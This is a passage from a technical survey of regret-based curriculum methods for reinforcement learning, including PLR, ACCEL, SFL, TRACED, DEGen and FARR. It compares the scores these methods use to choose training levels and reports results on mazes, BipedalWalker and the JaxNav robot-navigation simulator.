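The minimax regret choice is to use policies 1 and 2 half the time each. The student then averages 0.5 on A and on B, so its largest regret is 0.5. Suppose half the training uses A and B equally and the other half uses random levels, nearly all of them ordinary. Over this mixture, policies 1 and 2 each average 0.25, while policies 3 and 4 each average 0.30. The student therefore switches to policies 3 and 4, and its regret on A and B rises to 0.7. If it trained only on A and B, policies 1 and 2 would average 0.5 and the others 0.3, so it would keep the minimax regret choice.

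Robust PLR updates the policy only from replayed levels, which corresponds to p = 1. The student still plays new random levels, but only so that the program can score them. With a replay rate of 0.5, the student therefore learns from only half of the episodes it plays.

The theorem assumes that the replay teacher always picks the levels with the highest true regret. In practice, PLR uses estimated scores, sometimes replays lower-ranked or stale levels, and can replay only what the random generator has already produced. As with PAIRED, no proof shows that training reaches the equilibrium.

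### Adding replay to PAIRED

REPAIRED (Replay-Enhanced PAIRED) replaces the random generator with PAIRED's learned teacher. When the teacher builds a new level, the student and the antagonist both play it, but only the teacher updates. In the other episodes, each agent trains on a level from its own buffer.

Here levels from both sources are chosen for high regret, so they don't give the student conflicting objectives. At a Nash equilibrium, the student has a minimax regret policy, whatever the balance between new and replayed levels. This result again assumes true regret.

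The researchers compared the methods on mazes and on the car racing game where PAIRED had failed. The table gives average returns over 10 training runs on eight test mazes and on the 20 Formula One tracks.

| Training method | Mazes | Formula One tracks |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

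Replay greatly improved PAIRED in both tasks, but the combined method, REPAIRED, still didn't beat domain randomization. Selecting from random levels worked better than selecting from the levels PAIRED's teacher built.

### From random tracks to Formula One circuits

In the racing game, a full lap is worth 1,000 points, minus 0.1 for each time step. The student receives a small image of the car from above and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. It trained on random tracks with 12 control points each, too few to reproduce any of the Formula One circuits used to test transfer.

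Robust PLR beat the original PLR by 126 points on average, although it made half as many policy updates. It also scored higher than AttentionAgent, the strongest earlier agent for the game, which averaged 477. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* reports that robust PLR trained for less than 0.25 percent as many simulation steps as AttentionAgent.

That comparison uses a single trained copy of AttentionAgent, which did better than robust PLR on 10 of the 20 tracks. AttentionAgent's scores varied much more between tracks. It scored 835 on Monaco and −192 on the United States track, while robust PLR's average never fell below 228. On many tracks, the worst of robust PLR's 10 attempts was also better than the worst from the other training methods, as one would hope from a method meant to limit the largest regret.

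The maze results depend heavily on how good the random levels are. The mazes in the table had at most 25 blocks. When the researchers allowed 50, random mazes had enough walls and corridors that agents trained with domain randomization solved almost all the test mazes after 500 million steps. In that setting, replay added little and PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. Dennis and colleagues had given their randomization baseline only 25 blocks, half as many as PAIRED's teacher.

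### ACCEL: editing levels that already work

PLR can only select from what its generator happens to produce. As a simulator gets more settings, a random draw becomes less likely to give a level at the edge of the student's ability. ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) searches near the levels that already have high scores. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* builds it on robust PLR, with these steps:

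1. The program fills part of the buffer with generated levels, which can be as simple as an empty room.
2. The student trains on a level from the buffer.
3. The program makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding or removing blocks in a maze or moving the goal.
4. The student plays the edited level without updating its policy, and the program scores it by positive value loss.
5. If the score is high enough, the edited level enters the buffer, where the program may later edit it again.

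If the student can already solve an edited level comfortably, the level gets a low score and stays out of the buffer. The surviving edits accumulate, so an empty room can become a complicated maze after a few dozen changes. The researchers followed one such maze through 63 generations of edits. Four copies of the student saved at different stages of training could all solve the 27th generation, but only the two latest did well on the 63rd.

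ACCEL relies on regret changing smoothly, so that a level similar to a high-regret level probably has high regret too. That is plausible for a slightly taller step or a slightly wider pit. In a maze, though, one added block can seal off the goal, and regret may drop to zero.

### Results in mazes and on rough ground

The researchers tested ACCEL on 12 unfamiliar mazes and on six courses in BipedalWalker, a two-dimensional simulator in which a two-legged robot crosses stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. Eight parameters set the obstacles, and each edit changes one parameter slightly. A return of about 300 on a course counts as solving it. The table shows averages over five training runs for the mazes and 10 for the walker.

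| Training method | Mazes solved | BipedalWalker: mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 62% | 61 |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 88% | 141 |
| ACCEL, starting from simple levels | 90% | 203 |

Editing explains most of the improvement in the mazes. In a shorter experiment, agents solved 79 percent of 11 test mazes when trained with random edits and 58 percent when the program drew extra random levels instead. They solved 74 percent when a trained network chose the edits, so random edits were good enough.

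The policies also solved some much larger mazes. ACCEL solved 53 percent of mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, which are more than three times as wide as those in training, and robust PLR solved 25 percent. At 101 by 101 tiles, the two versions of ACCEL solved 7 and 8 percent, and robust PLR solved 4 percent.

In BipedalWalker, starting from simple levels mattered more. Many random courses are far too hard for an untrained robot, and it loses 100 points if it falls. The researchers suspect that robots trained with the other methods often learned to avoid falling rather than to walk forward. ACCEL's robot could learn to walk on nearly flat ground before the edits added obstacles. It averaged 236 on the standard "hardcore" course, still short of solving it. A robot trained only on that course with the same algorithm reached 239.

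One small experiment, on a 7 by 7 grid, included something closer to a hazard. Touching lava ended the episode without the reward for reaching the goal. On test levels with 20 lava tiles, ACCEL scored 0.35 and the best version of PLR scored 0.25, a difference not much larger than the uncertainty in the averages. No method scored above 0.05 on a lava course designed by a person.

### Compute compared with POET

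ACCEL took the idea of evolving levels from earlier work, especially POET. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) pairs each BipedalWalker course with its own agent. It repeatedly mutates the courses, trains each agent on its course, and tries agents on each other's courses in case one does better than the current agent. *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (2020) describes POET's rule that a new course must be neither too easy nor too hard. For BipedalWalker, a designer had to define this by hand as a return between 50 and 300, whereas ACCEL uses its regret score.

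Training a population of agents takes a lot of compute. A standard run in *Enhanced POET* (2020), with 40 active courses, took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. ACCEL trains one agent on one graphics processor. Its main BipedalWalker runs used 2.07 billion simulation steps, less than 0.5 percent as many as the original POET work.

ACCEL produced courses in the hardest category by POET's thresholds for stump height, pit width and roughness, but its agent succeeded only 12 percent of the time on new courses from that category, compared with 1 percent for robust PLR. On six settings that POET's specialists had solved, ACCEL's average success ranged from 0 to 12 percent. This test was somewhat harder for ACCEL's agent, which faced a new random course with the same settings on every trial, while each POET agent had to solve only one fixed course. ACCEL used less compute than POET, but the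 comparison is only partly like for like because ACCEL trains a single generalist and POET produces a set of specialists.

### How much comes from an easy start?

ACCEL benefits from starting with simple levels, so an easy start might produce much of the same benefit without any regret score. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) tested this on five simulated four-legged robots in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*. They included a control that trained only on random levels scaled down to a tenth of their full difficulty, with no scores or buffer.

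On the Go1 robot, this control solved 62 percent of mild random terrains, compared with 54 percent for ACCEL, 46 percent for robust PLR and 35 percent for ordinary domain randomization. On terrain types that none of the methods had trained on, such as regular stairs and trenches, ACCEL solved 45 percent, the easy control 39 percent and robust PLR 38 percent. For this robot, an easy start accounted for the advantage on familiar kinds of terrain, while selecting and editing levels helped with unfamiliar ones.

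Gilewicz and colleagues compared the methods on 20 combinations of robot and test set. ACCEL was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in 11 of them, while robust PLR was in none. A hand-designed curriculum, which makes the terrain harder when the robot succeeds and easier when it barely moves, was the best or not significantly worse in 13.

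## Do the scores used in practice measure regret?

The scores used in practice don't reliably measure regret. PLR and ACCEL usually choose levels by positive value loss (PVL) or maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), two formulas that stand in for regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested both on a simulated wheeled robot and found that the levels these methods stored were mostly ones the student could already solve. Training on true regret worked well where the researchers could calculate it, which suggests that the problem was the scores rather than the aim of reducing regret.

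### A robot that steers by range readings

Most earlier tests used grid mazes, where the agent moves one tile at a time. JaxNav, a simulator that Rutherford and colleagues built, is closer to what a warehouse robot faces. A robot half a metre wide drives around an 11-by-11-metre map, where walls can occupy as much as 60 percent of the cells. Its inputs are distance readings from a laser scanner with a 6-metre range, the direction of the goal and its own speed. It sets its driving and turning speeds ten times a second.

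The robot gains 4 points for reaching the goal and a small amount for moving closer to it. It loses 4 points for a collision, 0.1 for each step it spends within 0.4 metres of an obstacle, and 0.01 for every step.

In this simulator, PLR and ACCEL either failed to beat domain randomization or beat it only after a lot of tuning. With four robots on the map, they failed to beat it.

### What the scores tracked

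To find out why, Rutherford and colleagues took the best policy that PLR had trained with MaxMC and ran it on random levels. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then reran the policy on each level and compared the scores with the success rate p and the learnability p(1 − p).

MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the robot had already mastered often scored as high as levels it was still learning.

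Learnability is not the same as regret, though. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and some policy can always solve the level, then regret is 1 − p:

| Success rate | Regret on a solvable level | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

As the robot's success rate falls from 1 to 0, regret rises steadily, while learnability rises and then falls. If all the levels were solvable, even true regret would have almost no linear correlation with learnability in a test like this one, so MaxMC's lack of correlation doesn't show that it fails to measure regret. Its relationship with success rate is stronger evidence, because a good regret score should fall clearly as the robot succeeds more often.

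The levels that each method stored during training point the same way. These are averages over three training runs:

| Method | Success rate on stored levels | Learnability of stored levels |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |

An ACCEL student training on its stored levels therefore spends most of its time on levels where it has almost nothing left to learn. Picking only the 50 highest-scoring levels did not help, because their learnability was also very low.

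Rutherford and colleagues suggest that the value network is the cause, since PVL and MaxMC both depend on its predictions. A robot that sees only nearby walls often can't tell a promising position from a dead end, so the predictions are poor and the scores are noisy.

Suppose two levels look identical at the start, but the robot always succeeds on one and succeeds a fifth of the time on the other. The network has to make the same first prediction for both, so it predicts the average, 0.6. The robot has solved each level at least once, so MaxMC, calculated from that first prediction, gives both a score of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The true regrets are 0 and 0.8. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis.

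### Sampling for Learnability

Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), doesn't use the value network to choose levels. It estimates the success rate by running the policy on each level. In single-robot JaxNav, it repeats these steps:

1. The program generates 5,000 random levels.
2. The current policy plays each level for 2,000 time steps, starting a new episode whenever one ends. It does not learn from these episodes.
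3. The program calculates each level's learnability from the policy's success rate.
4. It keeps the 100 levels with the highest learnability.
5. The policy trains on levels drawn at random from those 100 for 50 updates, and the program then starts again with new levels.

In the grid mazes, half of the training levels come from the store and half are new random ones.

Rutherford and colleagues justify the formula p(1 − p) by interpreting each factor. The success rate p is the chance that the robot has a successful episode to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it could still improve. The levels SFL selected had an average success rate of 59 percent and an average learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. In JaxNav, the selected levels tended to require a lot of turning around corners and obstacles rather than long routes.

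The main drawback is the extra episodes needed for scoring. Each round of scoring in JaxNav takes 10 million simulation steps, compared with about 6.6 million for the 50 training updates that follow. This adds little time on a graphics processor that runs thousands of simulations in parallel. A training run took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with PLR and 84 with robust PLR. Scoring would add much more time with a simulator that is slow or cannot run many copies at once.

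SFL also requires tasks that are deterministic and end in either success or failure. At the randomly opening door from the PAIRED example, the best policy succeeds half the time, so learnability stays at its maximum although the robot has nothing left to learn. For tasks with graded rewards, the researchers suggest using the variance of the return over repeated attempts. Monette and colleagues point out that when returns are 0 or 1, this variance is exactly p(1 − p). Using the variance does not solve the problem of chance, because a random door also makes the return vary.

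Researchers have nevertheless adopted the learnability score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses it to choose levels, citing the poor correlations as the reason.

### Testing each policy on its own worst levels

Earlier studies mostly tested policies on a dozen or so levels that people had designed. Rutherford and colleagues objected that such levels are arbitrary and don't test whether a policy is robust on its worst solvable levels. They proposed this test instead:

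1. Generate 10,000 random levels and keep only solvable ones in the set.
2. Run the policy for 10 episodes on each level.
3. Find the levels with the lowest success rates, such as the worst 1 percent.
4. Run the policy again on those levels and report its average success in the new episodes.

The result is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of success, a measure from finance for the average outcome in the worst share of cases. Each policy has its own worst levels, so a method can't do well just because its weaknesses differ from those the test designer anticipated.

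The second run corrects for bad luck in the first. Suppose a policy has a 50 percent chance of success on every level. In 10 episodes per level, it will succeed at most once on about 107 of the 10,000 levels, so its success rate on the worst 1 percent would appear to be under 10 percent. Running new episodes on those levels brings the estimate back to about 50 percent.

In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar success rates across all levels, but SFL was better on the worst ones. The same happened in grid mazes, where most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed tests. SFL also beat PLR and domain randomization in XLand-Minigrid, and it beat all other methods when four robots shared a JaxNav map. These comparisons used 10 training runs each for the single robot and the mazes, and five each for the other two tasks.

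The test has two gaps for a robot near people. It records only whether the robot reached the goal, so a crash counts the same as getting lost. It also draws levels from the random generator, so a hazard the generator rarely produces will have little effect on the result.

### Was regret the wrong target?

SFL's success may not be a reason to give up on regret, since true regret can work as well when every level is solvable. Rutherford and colleagues ran SFL's procedure on solvable levels only, with the failure rate, 1 − p, as the score. On these levels, the failure rate is the true regret if success counts as 1 and failure as 0. This was the only method to match SFL both on the worst levels and on the hand-designed tests, but it did poorly when the random levels included unsolvable ones.

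This oracle differs from PLR in both its training procedure and its score, so the researchers also swapped the scores between methods. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL did worse when it used PVL. This is evidence that the scores were at fault. SFL with learnability still beat every other combination, so the procedure probably contributed too.

One further variant gave the same score to every level that the policy solved sometimes but not always. It did worse than learnability but beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav and PLR in XLand-Minigrid, so much of SFL's advantage comes from leaving out levels the policy always or never solves. Another variant ranked the sometimes-solved levels by failure rate, which is close to true regret. It matched learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

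The failure in JaxNav therefore came from the approximation of regret rather than from regret as an objective. The maze experiments in which Monette and colleagues calculated true regret support the same conclusion. The XLand-Minigrid result is less favourable to regret, and suggests that the student can't always learn quickly from a high-regret level.

A developer could measure regret more directly by training a separate policy on each level until it is nearly optimal. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method, FARR, that does this. This training takes a lot of computation, so with a fixed amount of computing, getting better estimates means using fewer levels. Research since 2024 has mostly looked for scores that take less computation.

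### TRACED: adding prediction errors

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, try to repair PVL by adding what it leaves out. They split the regret from taking action a in state s into three parts:

regret(s, a) = error in the estimated best value of s + reward lost at this step + γ × value lost afterwards

PVL reflects only the first part, they argue. The value lost afterwards depends partly on how well the agent can anticipate what its actions will do. TRACED therefore trains an extra network to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. The new score is

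PVL + α × average prediction error,

where α sets the weight of the added term.

Cho and colleagues present a theorem stating that the added term reduces the worst-case error in the regret estimate. Their proof shows only that the prediction error, times a constant, is an upper limit on one part of the regret that PVL misses. That part may be smaller than the limit, and if it is zero, adding the term makes the score less accurate. Prediction error can also come from events that are unpredictable however well the robot acts, such as a pedestrian turning at random. The argument for the new score therefore depends on the experiments.

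TRACED also favors levels that seem to help the student with other levels, a property called co-learnability. After the student trains on a level, the program measures the average fall in the scores of the levels replayed next. If three levels' scores go from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the average fall is 0.1. The measure is rough because the student trains on several levels at once and the program doesn't separate their effects. The program ranks levels by their regret score plus a weighted co-learnability term, and otherwise follows ACCEL's procedure.

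The table shows the share of 12 test mazes solved, averaged over 10 training runs:

| Method | After 10,000 updates | After 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 23% | 41% |
| Robust PLR | 45% | 65% |
| ACCEL | 54% | 60% |
| TRACED | 66% | Not reported |

TRACED learned faster than the others, but robust PLR nearly matched it when trained for twice as long. The researchers stopped at 10,000 updates because both TRACED's and ACCEL's performance fluctuated in longer trial runs. In a separate comparison, adding only the prediction error raised ACCEL's result from 49 to 65 percent, while adding only co-learnability lowered it to 40 percent. Adding both raised it to 70 percent.

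In BipedalWalker, TRACED's average return was 90, compared with 50 for ACCEL after the same number of updates. Cho and colleagues count a course as solved when the return exceeds 230, and both averages are far below that. The TRACED walker crossed the course with wide pits in only 2 percent of attempts.

Cho and colleagues also tested TRACED on JaxNav with four robots, using the worst-level evaluation. It beat robust PLR at every level of risk and did about as well as SFL, without the extra episodes that SFL needs to estimate success. They used only three training runs and about a fifth as many updates as the original JaxNav study, so we can't tell from this test which method would be better after full training.

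### Scoring what the student let slip

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* gives a different reason why the older scores favour easy levels. PVL is high when an episode goes better than the network predicted, but episodes on hard levels tend to go worse. MaxMC is high only if the student has done well on the level at least once, which is unlikely on the hardest levels.

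The paper's replacement, maximised negative advantage (MNA), looks for good positions that the student reached and then wasted. In a deterministic simulator, a better policy could repeat the same moves to reach the best of those positions. If the value network is accurate, this gives a lower limit on regret:

regret ≥ max over k of [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)] − V(s₀)

The expression in brackets is the reward collected in the first k steps plus the predicted return from there. In practice, MNA makes a similar comparison from every step of the episode. It takes the highest such estimate over the next n steps, subtracts the estimate at the end of those steps, and averages the differences over all values of n, giving less weight to larger n.

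The earlier example, in which a robot either delivers a parcel past a spill or slips at the last step, shows how the scores differ. With the same predictions and settings, and assuming an earlier success on the level, the scores are:

| Score | Robot delivers the parcel | Robot slips |
|---|---|---|
| PVL | 0.291 | 0.022 |
| MaxMC | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| MNA | 0.047 | 0.173 |

PVL falls sharply when the robot slips, while MNA more than triples. A teacher using MNA would be more likely to return to the spill after a failure. However, MNA still relies on the value network, which may make large errors when the robot sees little of its surroundings. If the network overrates a position, MNA can give a high score to an unsolvable level. The program therefore sets the score to zero on any level the student has never solved.

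### Building the level during the episode

The same paper pairs MNA with a new kind of teacher, DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation). DEGen starts with an empty level and fills in each tile only when the student is about to see it. The teacher then receives the part of the score that comes from the student's next steps, whereas PAIRED's teacher receives a single reward for a finished maze. DEGen also doesn't have to design parts of the maze that the student never sees.

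The researchers compared the methods on ordinary mazes, on mazes where the student must fetch a key to open a door, and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The table shows the share of attempts that solved the hand-designed test levels, averaged over eight training runs:

| Method | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
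| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

The mazes with a key are the closest of the three to a rare hazard. In most random levels, the student can ignore the key and walk around the door. Only a few levels make the key necessary, and PLR was much better at finding them when it used MNA than when it used MaxMC. PAIRED did extremely poorly. Its antagonist had trained on the same levels as the student, so it hadn't learned to use the key either, and the teacher got little reward for building levels that needed one.

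When ACCEL was tested on Sokoban, the scores ranked in the opposite order. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and the researchers suspect that many of the solvable ones are already hard. If so, a score that favours easier levels may help. The best score seems to depend on how many hard levels the generator produces, which a developer may not know for a new robot task.

DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the training levels. Among students trained on 21-by-21 mazes with a key, those taught by DEGen solved 80 percent of the tests, compared with 43 percent for PLR with MNA and 31 percent for ACCEL with MNA. This advantage depended on the score used. A teacher that builds levels to maximise a flawed score will also learn to exploit its flaws, and with PVL or MaxMC as its reward, DEGen's teacher did no better than domain randomization and generally did worse.

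Training with DEGen takes about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL. DEGen also requires knowing which level settings affect what the student is about to see. This is simple to work out on a grid, but much harder for a robot with a camera. Some hazards don't fit this scheme at all. A slippery floor, for example, may look the same as a dry one.

### PACE: measuring the change in the policy

PACE, the method from Yuan and colleagues that scores a level by the size of a trial update, gives up on estimating regret. It tries to measure how much the student learns from a level now. The derivation assumes a single gradient step, θ_new = θ_old + α∇J, where J is the training objective on the level, θ stands for the policy's parameters and α is the step size. For a small step, the improvement is approximately

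ΔJ ≈ ∇J · (θ_new − θ_old) = (1/α) ‖θ_new − θ_old‖².

A larger change in the parameters therefore means a larger improvement. Yuan and colleagues call these assumptions idealised and offer the result as motivation. In practice, the program estimates the gradient from a limited sample of experience, so the estimate contains random error. Squaring that error always adds to the score. At the randomly opening door, the trial update would change the parameters even though the policy couldn't improve.

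PACE still had strong results in mazes. It led on the standard test mazes and solved 72 percent of much larger ones, measuring 51 by 51 tiles. In the survival game Craftax, it averaged 0.694 over the middle half of the results, against 0.618 for robust PLR. That lead could be due to chance, because the uncertainty ranges largely overlap (0.53 to 0.85 for PACE and 0.36 to 0.83 for robust PLR). Yuan and colleagues did not compare PACE with SFL.

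### Tests outside mazes and 2D walkers

All four approaches improved on PLR or ACCEL in mazes, but only two have results on anything like a mobile robot:

| Method | What the score measures | Tests outside mazes and 2D walkers |
|---|---|---|
| SFL | How evenly the student's attempts split between success and failure | JaxNav with one robot and with four; XLand-Minigrid |
| TRACED | PVL plus prediction error, with a bonus for helping on other levels | JaxNav with four robots |
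| DEGen with MNA | Good positions that the student reached and then wasted | Sokoban |
| PACE | Size of a trial update to the policy | Craftax |

XLand-Minigrid and Sokoban are also grid worlds, so JaxNav is the only test here with continuous steering, range readings and a penalty for collisions. None of these studies ran a policy on a physical robot. Rutherford and colleagues expect that JaxNav policies could transfer to one, because another team had already done this with a navigation policy from a simulator of the same fidelity.

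## Do these methods avoid unsolvable scenarios?

Regret-based teachers filter out most unsolvable levels if all failures are penalized equally. If some failures are penalized more than others, an impossible level can have high regret, and even a teacher that knows the exact regret may choose it. Teachers that use practical scores also often treat a hard level that no agent has solved yet as impossible. FARR and Feasibility-Guided Exploration try to identify which levels are solvable instead of relying on regret to filter them.

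### The zero-regret argument

Suppose no policy can succeed on level θ, and every policy gets the same return c there. The best policy for the level also gets c, so for any student π

regret(π, θ) = U(π\*, θ) − U(π, θ) = c − c = 0.

Whatever the value of c, the teacher prefers any level where the student could still do better, because that level has higher regret than this one.

The maze reward in the PAIRED experiments fits this description, because an agent that never reaches the goal gets 0 whatever else it does. Rewards for robots usually don't. In JaxNav, the wheeled-robot simulator from Rutherford and colleagues, a robot loses 4 points for a collision and 0.01 for each time step. With their discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stands still in open space forever loses 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 point in total. A robot that drives straight into the nearest wall loses about 4. If walls completely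 surround the goal, the robot that crashes has a regret of about 3, although neither robot could have succeeded.

A robot's regret on an impossible level where it hits walls may well exceed its regret on a solvable level where it reaches the goal by a slow route. A teacher with exact regret would then choose the impossible level first. Practicing there has some value, since the robot can learn to stop hitting walls, and its regret falls to zero once it fails with the smallest possible penalty. But this only works if the robot can tell that the level is impossible.

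### Why failure rate is not regret

Rutherford and colleagues report that scoring levels by failure rate, 1 − p, worked well only when they excluded unsolvable levels, because the score otherwise favours them. They published no figures for that variant.

The reason is in the definition of regret. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, regret is p\* − p, where p\* is the best policy's success rate. In a deterministic simulator where the robot can see everything it needs, p\* is 1 on a solvable level and 0 on an unsolvable one. The failure rate assumes that p\* is always 1. Some invented levels show the difference:

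| Level | Best success rate | Robot's success rate | Failure rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Corridor with a spill | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Very narrow doorway | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sealed corridor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing levels by failure rate is the same as choosing those with the lowest return, so it amounts to worst-case training and also favors unsolvable levels such as sealed corridors.

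In the last two rows, the robot fails every time at both the doorway and the sealed corridor, so any score that depends only on its success rate is the same for both. Learnability has this problem too, ranking both at the bottom, while the failure rate ranks both at the top. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a better policy could do.

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) avoids unsolvable levels, such as the sealed corridor, but it also ignores solvable levels that the robot has never solved, such as the doorway. A level has positive learnability only if the robot has solved it at least once, which proves that it is solvable. In JaxNav, the levels that SFL stored were considerably more solvable than those that PLR stored.

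### Scores that are too high or too low

An estimated score can be positive even when the true regret is zero. Suppose a robot is in a sealed maze where it can never earn a reward. The value network first predicts a return of 0.2, raises this to 0.6 when the goal comes into view behind a wall, then lowers it to 0.1. With the settings from the earlier spill example (γ = 1 and λ = 0.5), the three advantage estimates are 0.125, −0.55 and −0.1. Positive value loss (PVL) keeps only the first and gives the maze a score of 0.04, which ranks it above a level that the robot has mastered and whose return the network predicts perfectly.

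MaxMC handles this case better. The highest return the student has achieved in the maze is 0, so the score is 0 minus the average prediction, or −0.3.

PAIRED makes the opposite error at the narrow doorway. It estimates zero regret as long as both agents fail, although the true regret is as high as it can be. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* points out that this is likely early in training, when the antagonist also struggles on levels that are hard but solvable.

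### When almost every random level is impossible

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* offers the best evidence that a regret score can filter out unsolvable levels. In its experiments, the program generates a grid-world level and a task, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. Completing the task earns 1, and every kind of failure earns 0.

If the program draws the task and the level independently, the task usually involves objects that the level doesn't contain or that the agent can't reach, so only 2.7 percent of the pairs are solvable. This figure comes from a checker that works out which objects the agent can reach, which locked doors it could open, and in what order.

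With robust PLR and ACCEL, both using MaxMC as the score, the solvable share of the stored pairs rose steadily during training and ended near 100 percent. It rose faster with ACCEL, even though ACCEL's random edits can make a solvable pair unsolvable. Agents trained with domain randomization continued to train on mostly unsolvable pairs and solved almost none of the test problems.

The researchers then changed the generator so that tasks mentioned only objects present in the level, which made 83.4 percent of the pairs solvable. Policies trained with domain randomization now solved about 92 percent of the hand-designed test problems, as many as those trained with PLR and ACCEL, which improved by only 1 to 3 percent. With more complicated tasks that could branch, PLR did slightly worse than domain randomization under this generator. In these experiments, the advantage of regret-based replay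 came almost entirely from filtering out unsolvable levels. A developer whose generator already produces mostly solvable levels might gain little from regret-based replay.

MaxMC may have worked here because the job was easier than in JaxNav. Like the sealed maze, a pair the agent has never completed scores zero or less, unless the network predicts negative returns. Keeping only the pairs the agent has completed at least once is enough to remove every impossible pair. This also sets aside solvable pairs the agent has yet to complete, but easier pairs can teach it the skills for those.

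One of ACCEL's edits in this study guarantees a solvable pair of task and level. If the agent completes part of a task, ACCEL can create a new task on the same level, with the last step the agent reached as its goal. The new task must be solvable because the agent has just done it. Such edits were rare in the final buffer, probably because they apply only to attempts that end partway through a task.

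### FARR: a threshold for solvable levels

Worst-case training is most useful on solvable levels. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) proposes FARR, a method that finds these levels during training. In FARR, a level is feasible if the best policy for it can get an expected return of at least λ, a threshold the designer sets.

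The teacher, which they call the adversary, tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

- U(π, θ), the student's ordinary return, if level θ is feasible
- C, a large constant, if it is not

In the three-corridor example, the robot's returns were 9, 2 and −5, and only the sealed corridor had a best achievable return below 0. With λ = 0 and C = 100, the adversary's three values become 9, 2 and 100, so it picks the spill instead of the sealed corridor.

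Lanier and colleagues prove that this penalty is enough in theory. If C is higher than any return the student can get, an infeasible level is worse for the adversary than a feasible one whatever the student does, so no Nash equilibrium includes an infeasible level. The student ends up with the policy that worst-case training would have produced on the feasible levels alone, which makes FARR's decision rule maximin rather than minimax regret.

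The designer still has to choose λ. Lanier and colleagues suggest setting it to the lowest return an ideal robot would get in the conditions it will meet after deployment. A value that is too high removes hazards the robot should practise on. With λ = 9, for example, the spill would count as infeasible because even the best policy gets only 8 there. The researchers argue that tuning this one number is easier than writing rules for every combination of settings in a complicated simulator.

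To find out whether a level is feasible, FARR trains a fresh policy on that level alone and checks whether its return reaches λ. Training then follows Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), an algorithm for solving two-player games that keeps a growing collection of student policies and levels:

1. From a table of returns for every policy on every level, the program calculates an equilibrium mixture for each side.
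2. It trains a new student policy against the current mixture of levels.
3. It draws three random levels and trains a separate policy on each to estimate the best achievable return.
4. It adds the new policies and levels to the table, plays the missing combinations, and returns to step 1.

The trained student is a mixture of policies, and one is drawn at random for each episode. The adversary can only reweight randomly drawn levels and never actively searches for hard ones. This becomes a serious limit in a simulator with many settings.

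### Lava World

Lava World is a 5-by-5 grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary places a goal that the agent can't see, either on the platform or in the lava. The agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches the goal, for up to 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. With λ = −10, all goals on the platform are feasible and all goals in the lava are infeasible.

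Some failures here score worse than others. If the goal is in the lava, an agent that searches the platform for all 20 steps gets −20, while one that jumps into the lava straight away gets about −15. The searching agent therefore has a regret of about 5 on a level that counts as impossible. It can't remove this regret by learning, because it doesn't know where the goal is. Jumping straight away would bring the regret close to zero when the goal is in the lava, but raise it above 10 when the goal is on the platform.

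Lanier and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the goals:

| Training method | Goals it chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training | Only lava goals | The agent jumps into the lava at once |
| Domain randomization | Mostly lava goals | The agent also jumps |
| Regret-based training | Mostly platform goals, with some lava goals | A lower worst-case return on platform goals than FARR |
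| FARR | Only platform goals at equilibrium | The highest worst-case return on platform goals |

Like FARR, the regret-based teacher used a separate policy trained on each goal to estimate the best achievable return. A rough regret score therefore can't explain why it chose lava goals, which were part of the solution to the regret objective.

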